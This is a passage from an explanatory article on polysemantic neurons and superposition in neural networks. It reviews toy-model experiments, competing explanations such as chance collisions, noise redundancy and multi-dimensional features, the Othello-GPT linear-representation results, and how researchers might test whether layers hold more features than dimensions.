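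Superposition may also be related to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. In the toy networks, vulnerability to them more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how far this explains adversarial examples in real networks, for which there are other convincing theories.

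### Replications

Elhage and colleagues published the paper with comments from several outside researchers who had repeated the experiments. McGrath reproduced the basic results and the phase diagrams. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reproduced the basic results, the clusters of dimensionality, and the sudden drops in loss that occur when features jump between these clusters during training. Spencer Becker-Kahn obtained consistent results with very small networks. Marius Hobbhahn repeated the basic experiments and those with a ReLU in the middle layer, and got identical results.

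These researchers wrote their own code, so the findings are unlikely to come from a programming error. The toy networks have since become a standard test case. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), for example, used one to test a method for splitting a network's weights into parts, because the correct parts of the toy network are known.

Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also replicated the phase diagrams. He found that they look quite different with other activation functions, and his group soon published a theory of when features share dimensions.

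### Capacity as a budget

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues published that theory in October 2022, in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*. They treat a layer's dimensions as a limited resource that training divides among features. A feature's share, which they call its capacity, is between 0 and 1, and the shares can't add up to more than the number of dimensions. Shi and colleagues show that capacity and dimensionality are the same quantity, written differently.

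In the best division of capacity, a little extra capacity would reduce the loss equally for every feature that has only part of a dimension. Otherwise, moving capacity from a feature where it helps less to one where it helps more would improve the network. A feature keeps a full dimension if extra capacity would reduce the loss by more than this shared amount even when the feature already has that dimension. A feature gets no capacity if even the first bit would reduce the loss by less.

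Features share dimensions only if capacity has diminishing returns. If each additional unit of capacity is worth more than the last, it is better to give some features a whole dimension each and the others nothing.

To find out when returns diminish, Scherlis and colleagues analysed a network they could solve exactly. It has to compute a weighted sum of squares, v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + …, with fewer neurons than features. Each neuron squares a weighted sum of its inputs. A neuron shared by two features might compute (x₁ + x₂)² = x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂². The middle term is an error, but it is zero whenever either feature is absent. If features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the average loss is

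L = (k − 1) Σ(‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The first sum measures how badly the network represents each feature, and the second measures interference between pairs of different features. The earlier toy models had the same trade-off, but here the number k sets the balance.

Whether features share dimensions depends partly on their kurtosis, k, which for a feature x with variance 1 is the average of x⁴. Kurtosis is 3 for a bell curve and high for a quantity that is usually near zero but occasionally large. Scherlis and colleagues proved that if k is 3 or less, the best network can give a dimension to each of the most important features and ignore the rest. Above 3, a feature benefits less from each increase in its share of a dimension, and features of similar importance share dimensions.

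For a feature that is present with probability p and then equally likely to take any value in a range centred on zero, the kurtosis is

k = 9/(5p)

The kurtosis k exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6, which is close to the 4/7 in the worked example, although the tasks differ. Among the features that share, the most important can be up to (k − 1)/2 times as important as the least important. That is a factor of 8.5 at p = 0.1 and nearly 90 at p = 0.01. Sparsity matters in this model only because it raises the kurtosis, so features that are never exactly zero could share too if they are occasionally very large.

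The threshold of 3 depends on the network being quadratic and the features being independent. The budget argument is more general, since it requires only that extra capacity never does harm and that, for each way of dividing the budget, some arrangement of directions achieves it.

Scherlis and colleagues also compared how features are arranged in the two kinds of network. In the networks of Elhage and colleagues, features often split into many small groups, such as opposite pairs, so a researcher can rotate the axes until each one mixes only a few features. In the quadratic network, all the features that share dimensions form one large group, so every axis mixes many features under any rotation.

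### What might not carry over

Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They expected superposition and the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons to carry over. They were much less sure about the geometric shapes and the jumps during training, and suspected that the shapes were partly peculiar to their model. The quadratic network supports that suspicion, since its different task produced a single large group instead of the small shapes.

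"Toy Models of Superposition" argues that its models are realistic, mainly on the grounds that their predictions fit what researchers had already seen. Many real layers contain both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons. In InceptionV1, later layers have more polysemantic neurons, which the models would predict if high-level features such as floppy ears are rarer than simple edges. Neurons in the first feed-forward layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic. This layer may have to distinguish meanings such as "die" in English and "die" in German, each of which would be rare.

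These observations are only modest support, because researchers had made them before the models existed and nobody had measured how rare the features in question are. Incidental polysemanticity could also produce layers with both kinds of neuron.

The toy setup also strongly favored superposition. Elhage and colleagues gave the networks more features than dimensions and trained them to reconstruct every feature, whereas a real classifier needs to keep only what helps it classify. The experiments therefore prove that ordinary training can produce superposition when features are sparse and outnumber the dimensions, but they can't show that a shortage of dimensions made neuron 4e:55 respond to both cats and cars.

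Elhage and colleagues argued that superposition stands in the way of using interpretability to make AI safe, and they outlined three ways to deal with it. They did not know how sparse or important the features of real networks are, or how to estimate either. They also did not know whether larger networks would have more or less superposition.

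## The view that neurons can be shared without any shortage of room

According to the superposition hypothesis, neurons are polysemantic because a network has fewer neurons than features to represent. But a polysemantic neuron like 4e:55 could also form in a layer with enough neurons to give each feature its own. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for this and have produced some of them in small networks. If these mechanisms are also common in large networks, polysemantic neurons are poor evidence that a network has too few neurons.

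### Features that lie off the neuron axes

A layer may represent its features along perpendicular directions that don't line up with its neurons, as with features A and B, which lie at 45 degrees to the axes. Scherlis and colleagues list this as a separate cause of polysemanticity but chose not to study it.

The usual objection is that a privileged basis pulls features towards the axes. The strength of this pull depends on how often features occur together. Suppose that features A and B feed into two ReLU neurons along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). At strength 1, A alone gives the activations (0.71, 0.71), and B alone gives (0, 0.71) because the ReLU sets the negative value to zero. A later layer can read A as 1.41 times the first neuron, and B as 1.41 times the difference between the second neuron and the first. Both readings are correct as long as only one feature is present.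 When both are present at strength 1, the activations are (0, 1.41), and the readings are 0 for A and 2 for B.

Errors arise only when both features are present, as when two features share a single number. Sparse features occur together so rarely that training puts little pressure on the network to remove the mixed arrangement.

*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, a research note, gives a general argument that networks can share neurons between features even when they have room to separate them. When features are sparse, the gain from aligning them with neurons can be smaller than the effect of regularization (an extra penalty during training, often on large weights) or of random variation in the training updates. Its author also trained small networks to compute absolute values or the logical AND of pairs of inputs. Both tasks have a perfect solution with cleanly separated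 neurons, but the networks often got stuck at slightly worse solutions. Much wider networks reached zero error but still settled on polysemantic solutions, though the note gives no figures for this result.

Sometimes the task itself calls for mixing. To multiply two numbers, a layer of ReLU neurons can use the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

and approximate each square with a few straight segments. Some neurons then respond to x + y and others to x − y, which lie at 45 degrees to x and y. A researcher who varied one input at a time would call these neurons polysemantic, although the layer represents only two quantities. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* similarly suggests that mixed selectivity may account for some polysemantic neurons.

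The idea of rotated features only partly explains real networks. If features lay in arbitrary directions, rotating AlexNet's axes would not have eliminated most of the concept detectors that Bau and colleagues found. ReLU neurons, whose activations are never negative, also limit how perpendicular features can share neurons. If two features each occur alone and raise some activations from zero, every term in their dot product is zero or positive, so they are perpendicular only if no neuron responds to both. Perpendicular features can therefore share ReLU neurons only if they raise some activations and lower others from a level above zero. In the example above, A and B are perpendicular before the ReLU but not after it.

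The research note's author has not demonstrated polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, and thinks superposition probably causes a substantial fraction of the polysemanticity researchers observe.

### Features that land on the same neuron by chance

Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues argue in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024) that features can come to share a neuron by chance, even when there are enough neurons for each to have its own, much as two people in a small group can share a birthday. They call this incidental polysemanticity, and had set out the theory in a 2023 research report, *Incidental polysemanticity*.

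Their network resembles the basic toy model of Elhage and colleagues, with n features and a middle layer of m neurons. But m is at least as large as n, so every feature could have its own neuron. The network has no biases, and each training input contains exactly one feature, at strength 1. The weights start as small random numbers.

Lecomte and colleagues also added L1 regularization, a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute activations. This penalty makes the axes special, because the middle layer has no ReLU. It also starts a competition between neurons. Training pushes each of a feature's weights away from zero in proportion to its size, while the penalty pushes every weight towards zero with the same force, λ. If L is the length of the feature's direction, a weight w grows only if

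|w| > λ ÷ (1 − L²)

For example, if λ is 0.001 and L² is 0.99, the threshold is 0.1, so a weight of 0.12 grows while one of 0.08 shrinks. As the direction's length approaches 1, the threshold rises and more weights shrink to zero, until only one neuron represents the feature. This is usually the neuron that happened to start with the largest weight.

Any two features have a 1 in m chance of starting with their largest weights on the same neuron. In half of these collisions the weights have opposite signs, so one feature makes the neuron's activation positive and the other makes it negative. The interference is then negative, the output ReLU removes it, and both features keep the neuron. If the signs match, the features interfere, and at least one of them loses the neuron. Since there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about

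n(n − 1)/2 × 1/(2m) ≈ n²/(4m)

For 256 features, the predicted number of polysemantic neurons is 64 in a network with 256 neurons, 16 with 1,024, and still four with 4,096. When Lecomte and colleagues trained networks across this range, the number of polysemantic neurons followed the predicted trend, and the predicted factor of 1/4 was fairly accurate.

By this formula, a layer needs about 16,400 neurons, or 64 per feature, to bring the expected number down to one. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) uses a similar condition in a proof about sparse autoencoders. With at least n² neurons, it is very likely that every feature starts with a neuron focused on it alone, which the proof requires for that neuron to end up aligned with the feature.

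The experiment is good evidence that chance collisions can survive training, but its setting made this easier. A reader of the report objected that the features never occurred together, so sharing a neuron did no harm, and predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features were often present at once. Lecomte and colleagues agreed that the assumption matters but considered it fairly realistic, because most unrelated features rarely occur together. The earlier calculation for two features in one dimension partly supports them. Sharing did very little harm there when the features were rare, so any pressure to separate them would be weak.

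L1 regularization of activations is also uncommon in practice. But the 2024 version gives noise in the neurons as another cause of incidental polysemanticity, so the effect does not depend on L1 regularization alone.

A harder problem is that the two features in a surviving collision have opposite signs. But neuron 4e:55 has a ReLU, so its activation can't be negative, and both cats and cars increase it. Something else would have to distinguish cats from cars, such as other neurons that detect whether the picture contains an animal or a vehicle. Lecomte and colleagues suggest that context could do this, but their main experiment doesn't test it.

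### Sharing as protection against noise

Engineers add redundancy to messages sent over a noisy line so that the receiver can correct errors. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, propose that networks do something similar. Their main example of noise is dropout, a training technique that switches off a random fraction of neurons at each step. A feature that depends on a single neuron is lost whenever dropout switches off that neuron.

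Protecting a layer against the loss of neurons can lead features to share them. Suppose a layer must represent two features, with strengths a and b, even if it loses any one neuron. Giving each feature two neurons of its own takes four neurons. Three are enough if their activations are a, b and a + b, because both strengths can be recovered from any two of these values. The neuron for a + b is polysemantic, even though the layer has more neurons than features.

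Marshall and Kirchner estimate how much a network gains from such codes. If a layer can carry an amount of information C, and dropout removes a fraction D of the neurons in each of N layers, then a code without redundancy preserves about

C(1 − D)ᴺ

while a code that corrects errors preserves about C(1 − D), however many layers there are. With 20% dropout and ten layers, that is 11% of C as against 80%.

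To test this, they trained a very deep network to pass on its input under dropout. Information about the input did not decay exponentially from layer to layer, which suggests the network had learned to correct errors. They also trained image networks with different amounts of dropout and measured how many independent directions accounted for most of the variation in a layer. More dropout generally concentrated the variation in fewer directions, as they would expect from a more redundant code. In the language model GPT-2 XL, the variation was less concentrated, which by their account means less redundancy.

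These results are better evidence for redundancy than for polysemanticity. A layer in which every feature had three neurons of its own would also concentrate its variation in few directions, even though every neuron in it would be monosemantic.

Redundancy can even reduce superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, trained small networks to determine whether the number of 1s in various groups of bits was odd or even. They used a sparse autoencoder to estimate how many features each network represented. Dropout reduced the estimate by up to half, most sharply in narrow networks. They suggest that redundant copies of some features take up room that other features would have used. Accuracy also fell, so the networks may instead have learned less. But if redundancy is the cause, dropout can make neurons more polysemantic while the layer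 represents fewer features.

### What clean neurons cost

If polysemantic neurons are an accident of training, it should be possible to avoid them without making the network worse. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, tested this with 512 features, each present on one input in 64, so about eight were present at a time. Fixed random weights compressed the features into 64 numbers, and the network had to recover the strength of each of the 512 features using a layer of ReLU neurons. The input was therefore already in superposition, but the researchers could make the layer as wide as they liked.

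To score a neuron, they presented each feature alone and divided the neuron's largest activation by the sum of its activations over all features. They called the neuron monosemantic if the result was above 0.999.

Networks with 1,024 neurons, twice the number of features, all reached the same loss when trained at different learning rates, which set the size of each update, but their neurons were very different. At the highest learning rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the other four had neurons that were nearly monosemantic. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to a large fraction of the features. A shortage of neurons can't explain this, since a layer of the same size could do the task equally well with neurons that were monosemantic or nearly so.

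The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which filter out weak interference. To encourage such neurons, Jermyn and colleagues started the biases at around −1 and let them decay slowly towards zero during the first half of training. Networks trained at every learning rate then became highly monosemantic, with a similar loss. Each kept 65 polysemantic neurons, one more than the number of inputs. Together, these neurons slightly raised each output in proportion to the apparent strength of its feature.

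What clean neurons cost depended on the width of the layer:

| Number of neurons, for 512 features | Loss with negative starting biases, compared with ordinary ones |
|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | No detectable difference |
| 256 to 512 | Slightly higher |
| More than 512 | Lower |

In this task, monosemantic neurons therefore never increased the loss, and they reduced it once there were more neurons than features. When the network had to compute absolute values, the more monosemantic solutions also had lower loss, but they were harder to reach in training. Starting with a negative bias worked only if the bias also decayed slowly.

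The comparison across widths also supports the superposition view. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively conclude that a network uses polysemantic neurons to make up for having too few neurons. Adding neurons requires more computation, however. They tried to reduce the computation by removing some of the connections, but the loss rose significantly.

### How to tell the causes apart

Defenders of superposition can accept all of these mechanisms. Lecomte and colleagues say that their mechanism doesn't rule out the usual explanation, and Marshall and Kirchner expect a network with more features than neurons to use superposition. In such a network, some neurons have to be shared, whatever the starting weights or the noise.

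Some of the older evidence also fits superposition better than chance collisions. In the model of Lecomte and colleagues, each feature ends up on one neuron, whereas the car signal in InceptionV1 spreads across several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Superposition predicts this spreading, but redundancy could produce it too. The neuron that responded to both igloos and clean rooms looks more like a chance collision, although a network short of neurons might also pair its rare features arbitrarily.

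The causes differ more clearly in what should happen when researchers change the network:

| Cause | With more neurons | With different initialization or training | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few neurons | Sharing can end once each feature has a neuron | Different features share, but sharing remains | A wider layer, or a search for more directions than neurons |
| Features off the axes | No direct effect | The mixtures change and may disappear | A rotation of the axes |
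| Chance collisions | Sharing falls slowly, until neurons number roughly the square of the features | Different pairs share, or none do | Changes to training, or splitting shared neurons |
| Protection against noise | More room for redundancy | Sharing depends on the amount of noise | Less noise, or reading neurons together |

Sparsity is a less useful test on its own, because rarer features make sharing less harmful under all but the last of these explanations. It is more informative in a layer with plenty of neurons, where sharing should increase as features become rarer if rotation or chance causes it, but should not occur at all, however rare the features are, if the cause is a shortage of neurons.

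In a model with 1,024 neurons, Jermyn and colleagues found that neurons became more polysemantic as features became more common. Almost no monosemantic neurons remained when about 128 features were present at once, probably because 64 input numbers can't identify that many active features exactly. Interference from an earlier layer can therefore affect neurons even in a layer with ample room.

If features are merely rotated relative to the neurons, researchers need only find the right axes. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* warns that methods from disentangled representation learning, which tries to separate the underlying factors in data, mostly assume fewer factors than dimensions. They may therefore solve this easier problem without resolving superposition.

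Widening a layer has the opposite weakness. For 10,000 features, 10,000 neurons would be enough to make superposition unnecessary, but by the formula for chance collisions, it would take 25 million to reduce the expected number of shared neurons to one. Changing the training would take far fewer resources. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests copying a shared neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies, so that later layers receive the same total as before. Researchers would then add a little noise to the incoming weights and train further, in the hope that each copy comes to represent one feature. Lecomte and colleagues offered this as a possibility and did not report testing it.

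## The view that the fault lies in what is counted as a feature

Superposition and chance collisions both explain how a cat feature and a car feature could share a neuron, but they assume that the network uses "cat" and "car" as features. Some researchers doubt this and suspect that neurons look polysemantic because observers are looking for the wrong features. The network's features might not be directions, or each might need several dimensions. They might also be properties that the observer has overlooked, such as spelling, or concepts that people don't have.

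### Meaning that changes with scale

If a feature is a direction and its strength is the magnitude along that direction, scaling up the activations should make the same features stronger. Sid Black, Lee Sharkey and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1 in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*. They multiplied all the activations that a photograph of a cougar produced in one layer by the same factor. When they ran the later layers on the result, the network classified the cougar as a cheetah.

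ReLUs can make the direction that represents a feature change with the feature's strength. Suppose a feature of strength s feeds two neurons, which compute ReLU(s) and ReLU(s − 2). At s = 1 their activations are (1, 0), and at s = 4 they are (4, 2), which is a different direction. Later layers may therefore treat a strong version of the feature as a different feature.

Black and colleagues describe this in terms of polytopes, which are regions with flat sides. Each ReLU neuron divides its input space into a part where it is on and a part where it is off. Two neurons can divide a plane into four regions, and more neurons and layers divide it further. Within a region, no neuron switches on or off, so the network applies a single linear map plus a constant. The map differs in another region, so the same direction can have a different meaning there. In this view, an InceptionV1 neuron that responds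 to dog noses and metal poles looks polysemantic because its axis overlaps with several regions, each with one meaning.

Black and colleagues tested three predictions:

- Small regions should have one meaning. When they clustered activations from InceptionV1 and GPT-2, most clusters did, such as those for a type of animal or for strings of DNA. This is weak evidence, because similar inputs tend to produce similar activations whether or not features are directions.
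- Boundaries should be denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. They were, although the difference was small. It grew towards the output and was absent in an untrained network.
- As the activations are scaled, the network's answer should change where boundaries are dense. This was only partly true. The boundaries were densest about halfway between the original activations and zero, but the answer often changed when the activations were scaled up, where there were few boundaries.

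They also searched both networks for directions that account for much of the activity. Most of these directions kept one meaning across regions, even though the neurons looked highly polysemantic. This suggests that directions can still serve as the units of analysis, but that neurons are the wrong directions to use.

Another weakness of the cougar experiment is that biases can change a network's answer under scaling even if it has no ReLUs. For example, if one class scores s and another scores 3s − 6, the second overtakes the first at s = 3. The experiment therefore shows that the scale of the activations matters, but not that the features are nonlinear. Critics also objected that the scaled activations were far outside the normal range. Black and colleagues agreed, and said they had hoped polytopes would show where that range ends.

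The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and nobody knows how to break this description into features that researchers can study separately. Black and colleagues wrote that they were "not sure" whether the gains outweigh the drawbacks.

### Features that need several dimensions

A less drastic proposal keeps linear spaces but allows a feature to occupy more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a feature reducible if rotating and shifting the axes can split it into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active together. For example, latitude and longitude might vary independently, while dog breeds that each have their own direction would never be active together. Anything that can't be split in either way is a true multi-dimensional feature.

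The standard example is a circle on which each day of the week has an angle θ and coordinates (cos θ, sin θ). The squares of the two coordinates always add up to 1, so each coordinate limits the other, whichever way the axes are rotated. With Monday at angle 0, the first coordinate is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, and negative for the other days. Someone who studied that direction alone would find a vague feature for days around Monday and would not see that the seven days form a circle.

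Engels and colleagues looked for multi-dimensional features with sparse autoencoders, which rebuild activations as sums of a few learned directions. They sorted the directions learned from GPT-2 into 1,000 groups by similarity. Three of the groups represented days of the week, months and the years of the 20th century, each as a circle in calendar order. Their tests ranked these groups 9th, 28th and 15th for irreducibility. They found few other multi-dimensional features that they could interpret, and didn't know whether few existed or their method had missed them.

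To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave two open language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 questions about days correctly and 125 of 144 about months. The researchers then located the circle for the starting day, moved the model's position on it to another day, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. When they tried positions inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

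This is good evidence that the plane of the circle carries the starting day and that later layers use it, but it doesn't show that the model finds the answer by moving round the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B, instead works out six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activations from month questions into ordinary addition prompts, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and never answered with a month. The model had combined the inputs by layer 18, but a circle for the answer did not reliably appear until layers 22 to 25.

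The addition still involves multi-dimensional features. The model represents the sum on several circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and 28 neurons in layer 18 help compute it for months, days, hours and plain numbers. One of these neurons might respond to "six months after August", "four hours after 10:00" and "6 + 8". Someone who looked only at the texts could easily call it polysemantic, although the sum is 14 in all three.

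### One circle or seven points

Engels and colleagues also reported that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Their definition doesn't require continuity, but continuity would have strengthened the case for treating the circle as one feature.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day along the ring changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance in a direction off the ring, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one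 to two hours. In ordinary web text, the activations formed seven clusters with little between them after Gupta and colleagues subtracted the effect of the preceding words.

The days may therefore be seven separate features that happen to form a circle. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Lucas Prieto and colleagues explain how this could happen. They trained a small network to compress lists of the words in Wikipedia passages, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, into 1,000 dimensions. The directions for the 12 months formed a circle, although nothing in the task refers to the calendar. January appears with December and February more often than with August, so the network benefits from giving neighbouring months similar directions. "December" also helps it reconstruct "Christmas". With enough dimensions, the circle disappeared, as it had with their 12 artificial features.

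This can't explain every such shape. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to say whether one US city lies in a given direction, such as north-west, from another. No pair of cities appeared more than once, so the network couldn't learn a map from which cities occur together, but it still learned their coordinates. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the directions for the coordinates, and to 22% when they removed those directions. They call such features value-coding, because they represent a quantity rather than the presence of a thing.

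For days and months, the evidence now favours separate features shaped by which words occur together, while the circles used in addition look like genuine representations of a quantity. The difference affects how features are counted. Seven separate day features in a plane are in superposition because they outnumber its two dimensions, whereas a single two-dimensional feature fits the plane exactly. Engels and colleagues keep the hypothesis that a layer represents many more features than it has dimensions, but in their version some features are planes or larger spaces instead of single directions.

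### Different meanings, same word

A neuron that fires for "bank" in texts about both lenders and rivers may look polysemantic only because it responds to the word itself. Geva and colleagues had found a neuron of this kind for "press". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how far spelling accounts for such overlaps. They took 407 words with at least two unrelated senses from texts in which people had labelled each word's sense. They then compared neuron activations for pairs of sentences in which the target words shared both spelling and meaning, only spelling, only meaning, or neither.

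In all nine language models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, sharing a spelling produced more similar activations than sharing a meaning. In the largest model, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning. They summarised the effect as

R = (same spelling only − same meaning only) ÷ (both the same − neither the same)

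A positive R means spelling matters more than meaning. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the early layers to 0.29 in the late ones. For the vectors that enter the first layer, R ranged from 0.71 to 0.88 across models. These figures suggest that a model starts with the word and gradually determines which meaning applies.

Among the inputs that activated neurons flagged as polysemantic, about 57% of pairs shared a word. Ait Hou and Hwa chose only ambiguous words and warn that the figure doesn't apply to text in general, so it may overstate the error in the usual measures. When they corrected a standard score for spelling, only 6.5% of the flagged neurons in GPT-2's layer 6 lost the label, and 10.4% on average across layers. They consider these figures lower bounds, since the correction covered only the 50 neurons that best detected each word.

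A neuron that doesn't distinguish two senses of a word may also respond to many other words. Ait Hou and Hwa describe a direction, learned by a sparse autoencoder, that responds about equally to both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance". They conclude that it encodes the form of words, but these words have no spelling in common, so this explanation doesn't make the direction look any less mixed. Spelling also can't explain neuron 4e:55, which belongs to a network that processes only images.

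### Concepts that people lack

Suppose a network monitors a container of gas and one of its directions tracks entropy, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements fit what can be observed from outside. The direction responds more strongly when the gas gets warmer, and also when someone removes a partition and lets two different gases mix, even if the temperature stays the same. A researcher who had never studied thermodynamics would probably conclude that the direction combines two unrelated features, one for heat and one for mixing.

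The researcher could discover the mistake by measuring how strongly the direction responds to mixing and to heating. Mixing one mole of helium with one mole of argon, from compartments of equal size and temperature, raises the entropy by 11.5 joules per kelvin. Heating the same amount of gas in a sealed container from 300 to 476 kelvin raises it by the same amount. A direction that tracks entropy should respond equally to both changes, whereas the responses of two unrelated features that shared a direction would match only by coincidence.

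Real networks contain milder cases. The labels for one neuron seemed unrelated, but Mu and Andreas recognised it as a detector of vertical rails. People could see that property once they looked for it. They might never notice a property that takes unfamiliar science to understand, or one that is useful only for predicting text.

But anyone can claim that cat faces and car fronts belong to a concept that people lack, and no list of images could prove them wrong. A proposed concept is worth taking seriously only if it predicts something new, such as how the neuron responds to an untried input or what happens when researchers change the neuron's activation. In a network trained on a board game, a new concept passed such a test.

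### Mine and theirs

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move can flip many of the opponent's discs. Kenneth Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), trained a transformer to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves in random games, without ever showing it a board. To test whether it represented the board anyway, they trained probes, small classifiers that read a property from a network's activations. A linear probe, which uses only weighted sums, did poorly at telling whether each square was black, white or empty, but a nonlinear probe did very well.

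Li and colleagues also used the nonlinear probe to change the activations so that they represented a different board. The model then predicted moves that were legal on that board, so it evidently used the information the probe had found. Together, these results looked like evidence that an important set of features was not linear.

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda found a simpler explanation for a neuron that seemed to respond to a white disc on one square and a black disc on another, but with the colours reversed on every other move. The neuron has two opposite meanings if discs are described as black or white, but only one if they are described relative to the player about to move, which is that the first square is "theirs" and the second "mine".

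A linear probe can't recover black and white from this code. Let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, and let m be 1 for a square with the mover's own disc and −1 for one with the opponent's. If 1 stands for black and −1 for white, then

colour = t × m

No weighted sum of t and m can produce this product, for the same reason that no single unit could pick out black circles and white triangles from colour and shape alone. Nanda suspected that the nonlinear probe had read t and m from the activations and multiplied them itself.

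Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, compared the probes across the model's layers:

| Probe | States it had to distinguish | Accuracy in the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, theirs, empty | 99.6% |

They could also flip a disc by adding a single direction to the activations at each layer. The model's predictions then averaged 0.10 errors for the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the intervention and 0.12 with Li and colleagues' more complicated method. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) separately found that changing a linear representation of the board at certain layers alters the predicted moves, with the effect appearing about halfway through the model.

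The linear representation hypothesis made a risky prediction here, because the published evidence seemed to count against it and researchers might have found no linear code. According to Nanda, Chris Olah had said on record beforehand that the nonlinear probe was computing something from linear features. Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the original study, expected the representation to be truly nonlinear, but he later co-wrote the paper confirming that it was linear.

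The result also shows how hard the hypothesis is to refute. Whenever a linear probe fails, a defender can reply that the researchers probed for the wrong feature. That reply was justified in the Othello case because the new features led to a simple intervention that worked, but it would be an empty excuse if nobody could name the right features.

Othello is a small, artificial world with a known correct description, so the result is only modest evidence about language models. The board doesn't fully explain even this model's predictions. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game onwards, the model sometimes computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it computed the complete board, and this became more common towards the end. It may use simpler rules when few squares are empty.

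The result also leaves open whether people can interpret most directions. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, treats the assumption that they can as separate from linearity. A network could represent everything along directions that mean nothing to people, or represent familiar concepts in a form more complicated than directions.

This example also doesn't help decide whether features outnumber dimensions. Each of the 64 squares has three possible states, which require at most two independent directions, so the whole board requires at most 128. The model has 512 dimensions, so it could represent the board without superposition.

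## Do trained networks hold more features than dimensions?

Language models learn about far more things than the Othello model does, and could well have more features than dimensions. If they don't, something else must explain their polysemantic neurons, such as features landing on the same neuron by chance or features that don't align with individual neurons.

### What would count as an answer

To show that a layer holds more features than dimensions, researchers need a list of features whose directions overlap, with more features on it than the layer has dimensions. They also need a readout, of a kind they specify in advance, that recovers every listed feature to within a stated error. Shi and colleagues measure how well a readout recovers a feature by

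R² = 1 − (average squared error ÷ variance of the feature)

A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means the readout does no better than always guessing the feature's average. The packing degree is the number of overlapping features that one readout can recover, divided by the number of dimensions. A packing degree above 1 means the layer holds more features than dimensions.

A result below 1 proves much less, because the researchers may have left features off the list or chosen a poor readout.

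The count can also be too high. If only one of 50,000 features is ever present at a time, a single neuron could represent them all by taking the value 1 for the first feature, 2 for the second and so on. An unrestricted decoder could then recover every one. Probes can also detect properties that a network never learned. Shi and colleagues cite a proof by Hänni and colleagues (2024) that a weighted sum of the neurons in a random, untrained ReLU layer can show whether any two of the layer's sparse input features are both present. A listed feature should therefore count only if the trained network represents it better than an untrained one does, or if later layers use it.

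### Why the readout matters

Take again two features that share one number, where the first adds 1 to it and the second subtracts 1. Each is present with probability p, independently of the other. A ReLU readout misses a feature only when both are present, so its average squared error is p². The variance of each feature is p(1 − p), which gives

R² = 1 − p ÷ (1 − p)

This is 0.89 when p is 0.1 and 0.99 when p is 0.01, so recovery becomes nearly perfect as the features become rarer. The best linear readout scores exactly 0.5 at every p, because half of the variation in the shared number comes from the other feature and a weighted sum cannot remove it. A researcher who tried only linear readouts would conclude that the layer represents both features badly, however rare they were.

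The same limit applies to layers of any size. If features are uncorrelated, their R² scores under linear readouts can't add up to more than the number of dimensions. With 1,000 dimensions and 5,000 such features, the average score is at most 0.2. This limit doesn't apply to many probes because they are classifiers, which add a nonlinear step by comparing a weighted sum with a threshold.

### Compound words in Pythia

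The most direct evidence from language models comes from sparse probing. A sparse probe is limited to a few neurons, so it shows how few are enough to detect a property. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Wes Gurnee and colleagues probed for more than 100 properties in seven open language models from the Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

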